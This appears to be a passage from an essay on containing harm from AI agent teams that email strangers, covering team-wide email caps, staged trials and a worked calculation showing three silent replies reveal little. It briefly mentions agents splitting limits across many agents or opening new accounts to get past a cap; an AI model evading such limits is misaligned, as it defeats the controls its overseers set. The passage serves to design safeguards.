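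A cap on the number of emails protects both reviewers and recipients. If each unwelcome email does 4 units of damage, a team limited to three emails can do at most 12 units, compared with 200 for a team that sends 50. The cap has to apply to the whole team, because ten agents with a limit of three each could still send 30 emails. The software also has to enforce the cap and keep agents from opening new accounts.

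### Three emails and three silences

Reid and colleagues also recommend testing agent systems in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. Suppose the volunteer-scheduling team follows this advice by emailing three of its 50 strangers, then waits a week and hears nothing.

How much the team can learn from this depends on how often people reply. Suppose that 10% of pleased recipients write back warmly and 5% of displeased ones complain. If 60% of the people on the list would welcome the email, the chance that any one of them stays silent is

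0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92.

On a better list, where 90% would welcome it, the chance is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905.

The chance of three silences is therefore about 78% with the first list and 74% with the second. If the team had thought the two lists equally likely, it should now put the chance that it has the better one at 49%, so three silences are almost no evidence about whether people want the email.

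Three emails in a row without a complaint make it unlikely that nearly every recipient will complain. If more than 63% of recipients complained, this would happen less than 5% of the time. But it could still happen if half of them complained.

The table compares rules for what to do next. Each email loses 1 on average with the 60% list and gains 0.5 with the 90% list.

| Rule | 60% would welcome it | 90% would welcome it | Average of the two |
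|---|---|---|---|
| Send all 50 at once | −50.0 | +25.0 | −12.5 |
| Send three, then the rest unless someone complains | −47.2 | +24.6 | −11.3 |
| Send three at a time and stop after the first complaint | −32.4 | +22.3 | −5.1 |
| Send three, then the rest only after a warm reply and no complaint | −10.6 | +7.2 | −1.7 |
| Send three and stop | −3.0 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

Stopping on the first complaint is sensible, but a trial of three recipients will rarely trigger it. Even with the worse list, there is a 94% chance that none of them will complain. If half of the displeased recipients complained instead of 5%, the trial would stop the plan about half the time. Waiting for a warm reply prevents most of the loss but gives up most of the gain from a good list.

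If the two lists are equally likely, every rule in the table loses value on average, so the team would do better to send nothing until it knows more. The trial limits the damage, but replies are too rare to show which list the team has. The team would have to find out another way, such as by reading the recipients' websites or asking someone who knows them.
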